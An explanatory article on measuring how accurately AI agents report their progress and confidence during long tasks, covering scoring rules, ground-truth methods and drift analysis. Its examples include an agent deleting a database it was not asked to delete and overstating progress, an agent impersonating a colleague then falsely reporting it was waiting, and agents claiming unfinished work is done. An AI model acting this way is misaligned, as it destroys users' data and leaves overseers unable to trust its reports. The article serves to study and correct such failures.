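# How AI agents' reports of their own progress drift over long tasks, and how to measure and correct them

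## What a progress report is and how its accuracy is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions in software, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and uses each result to choose its next action. A long task can take hours. A progress report is anything the agent says along the way about how much it has done, where the task stands or how likely the attempt is to succeed. To judge a report's accuracy, someone has to compare it with the actual state of the work or with how the attempt ended. Most of the methods for doing this are older than AI agents, and one of the main scores comes from weather forecasting.

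Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its customer orders from an old database to a new one, which means rewriting twenty modules of code and copying the records. The job succeeds if an automatic check at the end finds every order unchanged. For this check, the company has kept a digital fingerprint of each original order, which can verify a copy but can't restore a lost order. The agent takes 300 steps over four hours, where a step is one action and its result. At step 150 it writes, "80% done, 90% confident." It has in fact finished sixteen of the twenty modules. But at step 40 its copying script cut off every delivery note after fifty characters, and at step 60 the agent deleted the old database to free disk space. The agent finishes the other four modules without trouble, but the check finds thousands of damaged orders, and the run (the whole attempt, from first step to last)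 fails.

### Four kinds of report

The 80% is *reported progress*, the share of the task that the agent says is done. It is exactly right by a count of modules, but the agent was at 50% by a count of steps and at a different figure again by a count of intact orders. An error in reported progress is therefore meaningful only once someone has fixed the list of parts. The total can also change during a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the operations a task requires from the operations a run ends up using, and notes that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. An agent sixteen operations into such a run has completed 80% of the planned twenty but only 20% of the eighty it will perform.

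The 90% is *stated confidence*, the probability the agent gives that the task will end in success. The outcome is still in the future, and it will be either success or failure. In the migration, the correct probability was zero from step 60 onward. Usually it takes a collection of runs to show that a stated confidence was wrong, because a single failure after "90%" might be the one in ten that the agent allowed for.

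A *stage report* is a label for where the task stands, such as "not started", "under way" or "completed". Labels are easier to check because they are coarse, but a label can match what the agent is doing and still mislead readers about the task. In one log that Wang and colleagues analyse, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done.

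Another kind of progress report is the *claim to be finished*. It resembles the stage label "completed", but it is a separate category because when an agent makes this claim, the run usually ends or a person takes delivery of the work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists "declaring a half-finished job done" among the typical failures. The migration agent's claim at step 300 is also false, but less obviously so, because the agent has written all twenty modules.

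These reports can disagree even when each is made carefully. Around step 225, the migration has reached eighteen modules, so it is 90% done, but it is certain to fail. The reverse also happens: an agent that has spent three hours finding the cause of a bug may have written no code and still be almost sure to succeed. A study by Wang and colleagues bears on how common the first pattern is. They looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure in each of 95 failed runs. The median fault entered 18% of the way into the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. This doesn't establish that most failing runs are lost after the first fifth, because a fault may still be repairable after it enters, and a language model did the annotation. In 72% of the runs, though, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, so the agents could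 often have given a better report from what they had already seen.

### Who writes the reports and who acts on them

A model on its own only produces text. The software that turns it into an agent is called the *harness*, or scaffold. It runs the tools, returns their results to the model, stores or summarises what happened earlier, and determines whether the run continues. Chen and colleagues define the agent as the model with its prompting, excluding the harness, while Wang and colleagues include the harness. Including it is safer for measurement, because the harness determines what the model can see when it reports. If the harness has compressed the first hundred steps of the migration into a paragraph, the model may no longer see any record of the deleted database at step 150. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a model in a particular harness and may not hold for the same model in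 another one.

The harness can also issue a report that no agent wrote. Among 58 failed runs of one hand-built system, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating model and the harness had then produced the final answer itself. Anyone counting claims of completion therefore has to check first whether an agent or the harness made them.

Many harnesses let the model decide when to stop, so its claim to be finished ends the run. People also rely on progress reports to supervise work they do not watch, and the share of work they do not watch increases as tasks grow.

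The usual measure of that growth is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To find it, METR times human experts on most of its test tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, fits a logistic curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The latest measurements are in METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour.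 It now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The rate at which time horizons are growing is more certain than their actual length. Human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The hours express how difficult a task is, rather than how long an agent takes, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At a quarter of the human time, a forty-hour task would be a ten-hour run, which is still far longer than most people will sit and watch. About half the runs on tasks at the horizon fail, by definition.

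### Four scores on ten runs

The scores below apply to stated confidence. Other kinds of report are simpler to score. Reported progress is scored by subtracting the true share from the reported share, stage labels by counting the correct ones, and claims to be finished by counting the false ones. Suppose a team records the agent's stated confidence halfway through each of ten runs, and four runs succeed. The "Mixed" column shows what the agent said, and run 3 is the database migration. The other two columns show what two different reporters might have said about the same runs.

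| Run | Outcome | Mixed | Constant | Ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | success | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 3 | failure | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 4 | failure | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 5 | success | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 6 | failure | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 7 | failure | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 8 | failure | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 9 | success | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
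| 10 | failure | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

There are n runs. For run i, pᵢ is the stated confidence and yᵢ is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The **overconfidence gap** is mean confidence minus the success rate:

gap = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

For the mixed agent, the gap is 0.68 − 0.40 = 0.28. A positive gap means overconfidence, which most measurements of agents show. With only ten runs, the standard error is about 0.19, so the team could not yet be sure whether the true gap was positive or negative.

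A gap near zero can hide large errors that cancel. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) prevents some of that cancelling by sorting the runs into bins of similar confidence and comparing confidence with success inside each bin b, which holds n_b runs:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |mean confidence in b − success rate in b|

The mixed agent reported only three values, so three bins are enough. Half of the runs where it reported 0.90 succeeded, as did a quarter of those at 0.70 and half of those at 0.20. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.40. This is larger than the gap because the agent was too pessimistic about runs 9 and 10. ECE adds that pessimism to the total error, while the gap subtracts it from the optimism in the other runs.

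However, ECE depends on the bins. Putting all ten runs into one bin lowers it to 0.28, the same as the gap. Small bins can raise it. If an agent gives each of two runs a 50% chance of success and is exactly right about the odds, their bin will still show an error of 0.25 on average, because half the time both runs succeed or both fail. An ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the bins and the number of runs.

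The **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. In the form now usual for yes-or-no outcomes it is the mean squared error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0. The mixed agent scores 0.388, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. Unlike ECE, this score gives a forecaster the best expected result for stating the probability it actually believes.

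**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. Pair every successful run with every failed one, and ask how often the success had the higher stated confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (S × F)

W is the number of pairs in which the success had the higher number, T is the number of ties, and S and F are the numbers of successes and failures. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The mixed agent gets 9 right and ties 8, so its AUROC is (9 + 8/2)/24 = 13/24, or 0.54. A random ordering scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

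### Calibrated and useless, or miscalibrated and useful

The two remaining columns show why one score is never enough.

| Reporter | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.54 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Ranker | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.435 | 1.00 |

The constant reporter states the base rate, 40%, every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the runs succeed, and it has the best Brier score of the three reporters. But its reports would not help a supervisor with time to inspect three runs out of ten choose which three to open. The ranker is extremely overconfident, giving 85% to every run that fails. Yet anyone who has seen its past reports can set a cutoff at 90% and know the outcome of each run.

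The Brier score mixes these two qualities, and a decomposition that another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, published in 1973 pulls them apart again. When runs with the same stated value form a group,

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the stated value and the success rate of its group. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and does not depend on the reports. The Brier score is miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, which gives 0.163 − 0.015 + 0.24 for the mixed agent, 0 − 0 + 0.24 for the constant reporter, and 0.435 − 0.24 + 0.24 for the ranker. Replacing the ranker's 0.95 with 1 and its 0.85 with 0 removes all its miscalibration and reduces its Brier score to zero.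 The constant reporter's score can't be improved this way, because its reports don't distinguish one run from another.

Reports on real tasks could carry a lot of that kind of information. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on around a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that said 50% for every task would be roughly calibrated over that group and have a Brier score of 0.25. An agent that said 100% for the sure successes, 0% for the sure failures and 50% for the rest would score about 0.08, if the mixed third succeeds half the time.

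An agent can get a high AUROC by knowing before its first step which tasks are hard, without noticing anything about how the current run is going. Comparing only runs of the same task removes that advantage.

People have trouble with such forecasts too. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often seen similar plans overrun. Their explanation was that planners focus on the parts of the particular project and its likely obstacles, and neglect how comparable projects turned out. Their remedy was to start from the average outcome of comparable projects and adjust it only as far as such details have predicted outcomes in the past. For the ten runs, that means starting from the constant reporter's 40% and adjusting it toward the agent's own number according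 to how accurate the agent's past ranking has been.

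## Setting the true state of a task and asking the agent for a report

In the database migration, "80% done" matched the count of modules but not the count of intact orders. A team that evaluates progress reports has to choose which measure to check them against before the first run. Otherwise, it can pick whichever one makes the agent look best. The team also has to decide how to ask for reports, and asking can change both the agent's answer and its work on the task.

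### Reading the state of the work

The most direct way to find a task's true state is to check the environment, meaning the files, records and settings that the agent is changing. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, did this to check stage reports on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a phone company or a shop. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. To find the correct tag for a message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state before looking at the agent's tag.

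The state is the same when an agent is gathering information as when it is ready to act, so Wang and Wu had to accept either tag before the first action. An automatic key can also be wrong. Their first version checked the customer's service but ignored a further requirement in 20 of the tasks, which was to hand the customer over to a human. It therefore marked these tasks complete from the first turn and counted an accurate "not finished" as an error, until an audit caught the mistake. An easy way to catch this kind of fault is to score an agent that does nothing, since the key must be wrong if it marks any task complete.

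Replaying also works only if the environment can be reset to its starting point and the same actions have the same effects each time. A live website, for example, may change between runs. Saving a copy of the environment at each checkpoint avoids the replay but uses more storage.

To calculate the share of a task an agent has completed, a test designer needs to know the total amount of work, which can be set exactly for some tasks. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the abstract of a Wikipedia article and had it write queries to find the rest. The articles have 46 passages on average, and the true share is the number of passages found divided by the number in the article. A query retrieves a passage when a numerical measure of their similarity exceeds 0.65, so the number found depends on this threshold. One query, about the acceleration and weight of a Maserati MC12,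 retrieved three passages at 0.60, one at 0.65 and none at 0.70. Outside such a test, nobody knows how many relevant passages exist, so the method can measure an agent's skill at estimating this share but can't check a live research report.

### Milestones and their weights

Most long tasks have no such countable set, so test designers break them into milestones. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 571 tasks on Android phones, which take 26 steps on average. Annotators recorded the screen that shows each milestone is complete, and a run's progress is the share of milestones the agent reached. This measure captures partial progress that the success rate misses. The best models finished only 12.7% of the tasks, but average progress reached 50.47%.

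That measure counts all milestones equally. A more general version gives each one a weight:

true progress at step t = Σ wₖ mₖ(t) / Σ wₖ

Here mₖ(t) is 1 if milestone k holds at step t and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is its weight. Suppose a task has ten milestones and would take a skilled person 20 hours. The first eight take seven hours together, the ninth takes five and the tenth takes eight. The table shows an agent that always reports the exact count of milestones reached.

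| Milestones done | Agent reports (share by count) | Share by effort | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 15% | +25 points |
| 8 | 80% | 35% | +45 points |
| 9 | 90% | 60% | +30 points |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If its reports are scored by effort, this agent looks badly overoptimistic for most of the run and then recovers, even though it never miscounted. If the hard milestones came first, the same agent would look pessimistic. The choice of weights can create apparent drift or hide real drift. A team should set the list of milestones and their weights in advance, tell the agent both, and compute the error both by count and by effort. If the two errors show drift in different directions, the result reflects the choice of weights.

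Neither share is the agent's chance of finishing the task. Suppose the agent passes each of the first eight milestones 99% of the time, the ninth 60% of the time and the tenth 50% of the time, and can't retry. Its chance of finishing is 28% at the start and only 30% after eight of the ten milestones.

The true state of a task also depends on whether completed milestones still hold. In AndroidLens, GPT-4o judges a run in segments of about ten steps, working through an ordered list of milestones and moving to the next once it marks one complete. Progress scored this way can't fall, so an agent that completes a milestone and later undoes it keeps the credit. Detecting this requires rechecking every earlier milestone at every checkpoint, which takes little compute with a script but much more with a model that looks at screenshots.

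Some failures don't show up in a sum of milestones. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model judging a long run can pass it because many trivial successes mask the one failure that decided the outcome. In the paper's system, several models pick the milestones, check each one against screenshots from before and after the step, and audit the list for missing or lenient entries. A final model then weighs the whole record instead of just adding up the milestones. Because the system picks milestones after seeing the run, two runs of the same task can get different lists, so it is better suited to judging a single run than to comparing progress across runs. For the migration, a fixed list would be enough if the team added a separate condition that must hold however many modules are finished, such as "at least one complete copy of every order exists".

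### Hindsight and restarts

If nobody has written milestones for a task, a person or a model can read the finished run and assign a completion percentage to each step. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to train agents. The labels take little work to produce, and an annotator who knows how the run ended can account for damage the agent overlooked.

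Hindsight labels are a weak answer key for measuring drift. Ma and colleagues tell the annotating model to put the first step near 0 and the last step of a successful run near 100, and to give values that generally don't decrease. An agent that honestly reports a setback would then disagree with labels that the instructions had pushed upward. The prompt also includes the agent's own estimates, which may pull the labels toward them. Ma and colleagues do not treat the labels as truth. They write that progress has no objective ground truth in tasks scored only by outcome, and they instead test whether the estimates separate successful runs from failed ones. A team that must use hindsight labels should at least hide the agent's reports from the annotator and have a second annotator label some of the runs independently.

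Stated confidence needs a different kind of key, because it is a claim about a chance and a single run has a single outcome. Restarting the run many times from the same midpoint gives an estimate of the chance itself. The team saves the environment and the model's context at step t, lets the agent continue N times, and counts the successes:

estimated chance at step t = (1/N) Σ yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random trials. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STeCa*, used it to find the steps at which agents went wrong in simulated household tasks. They ran five continuations per step, with a sampling temperature of 1 so that the continuations would differ. Along expert demonstrations the estimate rose as fewer steps remained, as it should if each correct action brings success closer.

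A team can restart the agent from different steps to find when the task can no longer succeed. In the migration, some continuations from step 59 might succeed, because the agent could still copy the damaged delivery notes again, but none from step 61 would. The team could therefore tell that the "90%" reported at step 61 was wrong, even for this one run.

Estimating the chance of success precisely from restarts takes a lot of agent time. With five restarts, the estimate can only be a multiple of 20%, and its standard error is 22 points when the true chance is 50%. A hundred restarts reduce that error to five points. But for a ten-hour run with a checkpoint at the start of each hour, a hundred restarts from every checkpoint take about 5,500 hours. *STeCa* lists the computation required as a limitation. It also tests a less demanding substitute, in which GPT-4o rates each step directly. Agents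 trained on those ratings did almost as well, scoring 74.9% against 76.1% on unseen tasks in ALFWorld, one of the two household simulators. This shows that the ratings are good enough to train on, but not that they are accurate probabilities.

A team can measure the average overconfidence gap without restarts. Each run's actual ending is already one random continuation from each of its checkpoints, and the noise in these single outcomes averages out over a few hundred runs. Restarts are worth the extra work when the team wants to know about a particular run or step. They also require actions that the team can undo, which rules out sent emails and payments. The resulting estimate applies only to the agent and harness tested, since a stronger model might succeed from a checkpoint where this one would fail.

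### Four ways to ask

An agent can report its progress as a number, either in a field of each tool call or in a tag in its text before the call. The harness can also ask for the number in a separate call after the step and keep the answer out of the agent's context. Alternatively, a second copy of the model can read the transcript and judge the run.

Researchers have used all of these. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), the working model estimated, after every tool call, its chance of completing a software task within a budget of 70 calls. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), separate agents built on the same models as the working agents estimated the chance of success on 100 programming tasks. The estimating agents had read-only access to keep them from seeing test results.

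In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of asking one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for its confidence during web research tasks: the field in the tool call, the tag in the text and the separate call. They averaged results over two benchmarks of hard-to-find facts, one in English and one in Chinese. With all three formats, the confidence numbers ranked successful runs above failed ones poorly for most of the run, and much better toward the end. This pattern is therefore less likely to come from one format. But the comparison covers only this ranking, measured by AUROC, so the size of the overconfidence gap could still depend on how one asks.

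The exact wordings show another problem. For the tool-call field, Li and colleagues asked how likely *this step* was to find useful information. For the tag and the separate call, they asked how likely the *current path* was to lead to the correct final answer. An agent can be 80% sure that its next search will turn up something relevant and still expect to fail, so the difference between the first number and the success rate is not all overconfidence. The second question has a smaller mismatch. An agent that expects to abandon its present path may give that path 20% and the whole run 60%, and on the English benchmark 86.8% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction. The question should describe the event that the team will score:

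> What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that this run will pass the final check within its limit of 300 steps? Take into account any changes of approach you may still make.

Li and colleagues also tried a different model as an outside reader. GLM-5.1 read unfinished runs by GLM-4.7 on the English benchmark and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.680, against 0.560 for the working agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's own confidence was better, at 0.933 against 0.806. The comparison changed both the reader and the question, so the early advantage may come from looking for failed searches rather than from using an outside reader.

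When several models report on their own runs, each one judges different material. Kim and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same prepared sets of retrieved passages, and Wang and Wu wrote scripted conversations for a second test, StageIF, for a similar reason. Prepared histories isolate how well a model estimates, but they don't show whether it is more lenient toward its own work.

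Some reports will be missing or unreadable whatever method a team uses. Wang and colleagues ran eleven models on the full set of phone-company tasks in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. Seven models gave a tag at 93% or more of the checkpoints, and four did so at about 10% or fewer. One model, GPT-6 Astra, wrapped every reply in a data format that the scoring program rejected, so it scored zero at every stage. With the wrapper removed, 100% of its tags in the middle of a task were correct, and 48.1% of its tags after completion were correct. A team should keep the raw replies and count missing, unreadable and wrong reports separately.

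### When asking changes the work

An agent that writes "70% done" into its own context reads it again before its next action. Ma and colleagues tested the effect in a pilot on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Before each action, the model gave a percentage estimate of its progress and a short rationale, and the harness added both to the action prompt. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1.

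These drops amount to about ten and seventeen of the 256 tasks. The standard error of each success rate is about three points, so the smaller drop could be chance. Ma and colleagues ran two random seeds, but this helps little because the seeds controlled only the sampling of examples and random numbers, and neither the baseline nor the ordinary progress reports used either.

In one of the pilot's controls, the harness assigned a random percentage at each step and the model wrote a rationale to support it. Success again fell below the baseline, so text about progress may hurt performance whatever number it contains, and the pilot can't establish how much of the loss came from bad estimates. In another condition, the model first saw two example runs with progress labels added in hindsight. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%, compared with 57.8% and 45.3% when the same examples had random labels.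 The hindsight labels themselves therefore account for about two points, or five tasks.

Small models gave mixed results in the same study. Asking a 3-billion-parameter model for its progress raised its success rate from 12.5% to 16.4%, and random percentages raised it to the same figure. A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 14.1% to 10.9% with its own estimates and to 10.2% with random ones. It is evidently hard to predict whether asking for progress will help or hurt a new model.

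*The Unreliable Progress Bar* reports a larger loss: agents that had to write stage tags had a task completion rate 13.0 percentage points lower than agents that didn't. But the two groups also had different stopping rules, and 22.7% of the runs in the tagged group stopped because a tag was missing. The 13.0-point gap therefore reflects the combined effect of the tags and the stopping rules, and reporting may account for little of it.

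Any measurement that puts reports into the agent's context therefore needs a control arm with the same tasks, model and harness but no reports. The team should compare steps and cost as well as success rates, since an agent might succeed equally often but take longer. Small control arms can rule out only large effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 50% to 45%, a team needs about 1,570 runs per arm if the arms use unrelated tasks, and usually fewer if they use the same tasks. A third arm, in which the harness asks for each report in a separate call and discards the answer, helps show whether any harm comes from the agent rereading its reports.

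The safest procedure is to let the agent work without interruption and store everything the model saw at each step. After the run, the team asks the same model for a report for each checkpoint, giving it only the context it had at that point. If the harness had compressed the early steps into a summary by then, the model must get the summary and not the full log. Asking afterwards can't affect the run, and the team can try several wordings on the same runs. This procedure measures what the model would have reported if asked, so a company that acts on the updates its agent writes unprompted has to score those updates too.

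## Computing how the error changes over a run

Once a team has an agent's reports at several checkpoints and knows how each run ended, it can plot the error against progress through the run. But the curve can slope even when the agent's reports are perfect, mainly because runs have different lengths and the length is related to the outcome.

### Aligning, cutting and scoring

The team first decides which points in different runs to treat as equivalent.

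| Align runs by | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | Known while the run is going | Short runs are missing from later checkpoints |
| Elapsed time, or share of a fixed limit | Known while the run is going | Short runs are missing here too |
| Share of final length | Every run has every checkpoint | Nobody knows the final length until the run ends |
| Steps before the end | Shows the reports just before success or failure | Nobody knows when the end is near |

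Next, the team cuts each run at the checkpoint and uses nothing that came later. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues did this at eleven points from 0% to 100% of final length, leaving out runs with fewer than eleven steps. The rule also applies to numbers derived from the reports, so an agent's average confidence over the whole run can't be used at the midpoint.

The team then computes the overconfidence gap and the AUROC at each checkpoint, counting each run once, and plots them separately because either can change without the other. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) also computes a Brier score at each point in a run, always against the final outcome. It shows that the best expected score comes from reporting the probability of success given everything that has happened so far.

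### Why mean confidence should stay flat

Call that ideal report c_t, and write h_t for the history of the run up to step t, so that c_t = P(success | h_t). If an agent says 60% now but expects to say 70% on average after the next test result, it already has reason to say 70%. In symbols,

E[c_{t+1} | h_t] = E[P(success | h_{t+1}) | h_t] = P(success | h_t) = c_t

The middle step is the law of total probability, which says that averaging the chance of success over everything that could happen next gives the chance of success now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. Individual reports can change a lot, but their mean over all runs should stay the same from the first checkpoint to the last, apart from chance variation, so a predictable rise or fall is an error.

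The table shows an ideal forecaster on ten invented runs, each with a limit of 300 steps. The checkpoints are at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of that limit. Runs 1 and 2 finish at step 180, and the other eight use all 300 steps.

| Runs | Outcome | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | success | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 (carried) | 1.00 (carried) |
| 3 | success | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
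| 4–6 | failure | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 7 | success | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 8–10 | failure | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| **Mean, all ten** | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Mean, still running** | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **AUROC, all ten** | | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The mean over all ten runs stays constant, and the gap is zero throughout. AUROC rises because the forecaster learns more about each run, so a rising AUROC is not drift. If another agent reports 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% at the four checkpoints in every run, its AUROC stays at 0.50 while its gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, which is front-loaded optimism.

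The row for runs still going shows why the team must carry finished runs forward. If the team drops runs 1 and 2 when they end, the forecaster's mean confidence seems to fall by 15 points, even though the forecaster made no mistake. The value to carry forward is the agent's last report. If the team used the outcome instead, an overconfident agent's mean confidence would fall whenever a run ended in failure, even if the agent had never lowered its confidence.

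When every checkpoint covers the same runs, the success rate is the same at each one, so it cancels when the team subtracts one gap from another. The change in the gap therefore equals the change in mean confidence, and the team can measure drift without knowing any outcomes. The second agent's mean confidence falls by 30 points, so at least one of its first and last means must be wrong by 15 points or more. The team still needs outcomes to find out which. It also needs them to detect an agent that reports 90% confidence at every checkpoint and usually fails, because that agent's mean confidence doesn't change.

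A flat mean can also hide errors that cancel. *Martingale Score* (2025) therefore tests whether the current report predicts the direction of the next change. If reports of 90% usually fall and reports of 20% usually rise, the agent could have corrected both in advance. Another test uses the total movement of the reports. For an ideal forecaster,

E[Σ (c_{t+1} − c_t)²] = E[c_first(1 − c_first)] − E[c_last(1 − c_last)]

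In the table, the squared changes add up to 0.24 per run on average, and the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.24. The right-hand side cannot exceed 0.25. An agent that keeps switching between 30% and 50% adds 0.04 to its total with each switch, so the total passes 0.25 on the seventh switch.

Random noise in the reports doesn't bias the mean, but it distorts both of these other tests. If each report has a random error of about five points, fifty changes add 0.25 to the total movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using the fact that a report pushed up by noise tends to fall back at the next reading. The size of these reversals shows how much movement to subtract. In 300 simulated runs of an ideal forecaster with added noise, the correction reduced the excess movement per step from 0.024 to about zero. After the same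 correction, the reports of five language models choosing laboratory experiments still showed over-reaction to new data. Those reports stated beliefs about which ingredients or settings were best, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of success.

### Runs of different lengths

Dropout makes averages hard to interpret in real data too. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps. Between steps 3 and 4, mean confidence fell from 84% to 62%, but the gap rose from 16 points to 28. In between, 201 runs finished, 77% of them successfully, which lowered the success rate among the runs still going from 68% to 35%. These averages can't show whether the agent lowered its confidence in any single run.

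The gap among unfinished runs is useful to someone supervising live agents, because those are the runs they have to judge. But to make a claim about drift, the team has to compare the same runs at every checkpoint. The team should plot both curves and print the number of unfinished runs under each checkpoint.

Aligning runs by share of final length keeps every run in the average, since every run has a midpoint, but the position of that midpoint depends on how the run ends. Suppose a search agent has a limit of 100 steps. Half its runs find the answer at step 50 and stop. Half of the rest find it at step 100, so 75% succeed overall. A perfect forecaster gives 75% until step 50, then 50% for runs still searching. At 60% of final length, the short runs are at step 30, where the forecast is 75%, and the long ones are at step 60, where it is 50%. The mean forecast is 62.5%, so the perfect forecaster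 looks 12.5 points too pessimistic. The flat-mean test therefore works only with checkpoints that someone could identify during the run, such as a step number or a share of a fixed limit.

Whether reports are aligned by step number or by share of final length can even change the sign of the error. At the first step of the HotpotQA runs, the agent was underconfident by 17 points. When Lin and colleagues grouped the same reports by share of final length, the agent appeared overconfident in the first quarter of a run. The first step of a three-step run falls a third of the way through, so that quarter contained only the first steps of the 55 runs that lasted four steps or more. Of those runs, 35% succeeded, compared with 66% overall.

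In *Last Step Matters*, the agents' mean confidence fell from 77% at the midpoint of their runs to 65% at the end. Dropout can't explain the fall, and the search example suggests that aligning by final length would push the mean up toward the end. But the fall alone doesn't prove that the agents made an error, because they were rating their confidence that the current step would find useful information, and the martingale argument applies only to repeated forecasts of one fixed event.

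### Four ways to compute the ranking

Run length and task difficulty also affect AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of difficulty with an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that used no information from the runs and scored every attempt by its task's success rate would rank 81 of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure correctly, tie 18 and get one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC would be 0.50.

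The problem gets worse as a benchmark grows, because pairs from different tasks increase much faster than pairs from the same task. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of pairs involved different tasks or different models. A predictor given only each model's success rate on each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945.

To separate these effects, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines four versions of AUROC. Each one compares confidence reports from successful attempts with reports from failed ones, but they differ in which reports they compare:

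- **Pooled** AUROC compares any report from a successful attempt with any report from a failed one.
- **Between-task** AUROC first replaces each report with the mean confidence for its task, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks by difficulty.
- **Within-task** AUROC compares attempts at the same task, then averages over the tasks that had both successes and failures.
- **Depth-matched within-task** AUROC compares attempts at the same task at the same step number.

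The table gives results for an untrained 7-billion-parameter model on 128 tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulator. The last column shows the score from ranking steps by their number alone, with earlier steps above later ones.

| Version | Confidence, first three steps | Confidence, all steps | Step number alone, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Between-task | 0.83 | 0.88 | – |
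| Within-task | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Depth-matched within-task | – | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Over all steps, the step number predicts the outcome better than the agent's confidence does. Successful attempts tend to finish early, so most of the late steps belong to failures. Comparing attempts at the same task doesn't remove this effect, so the depth-matched version is necessary. Its score of 0.63 suggests that the agent has some ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one, though much less than the pooled score implies. This version is still limited, because the only successes left to compare at a late step are the slow ones.

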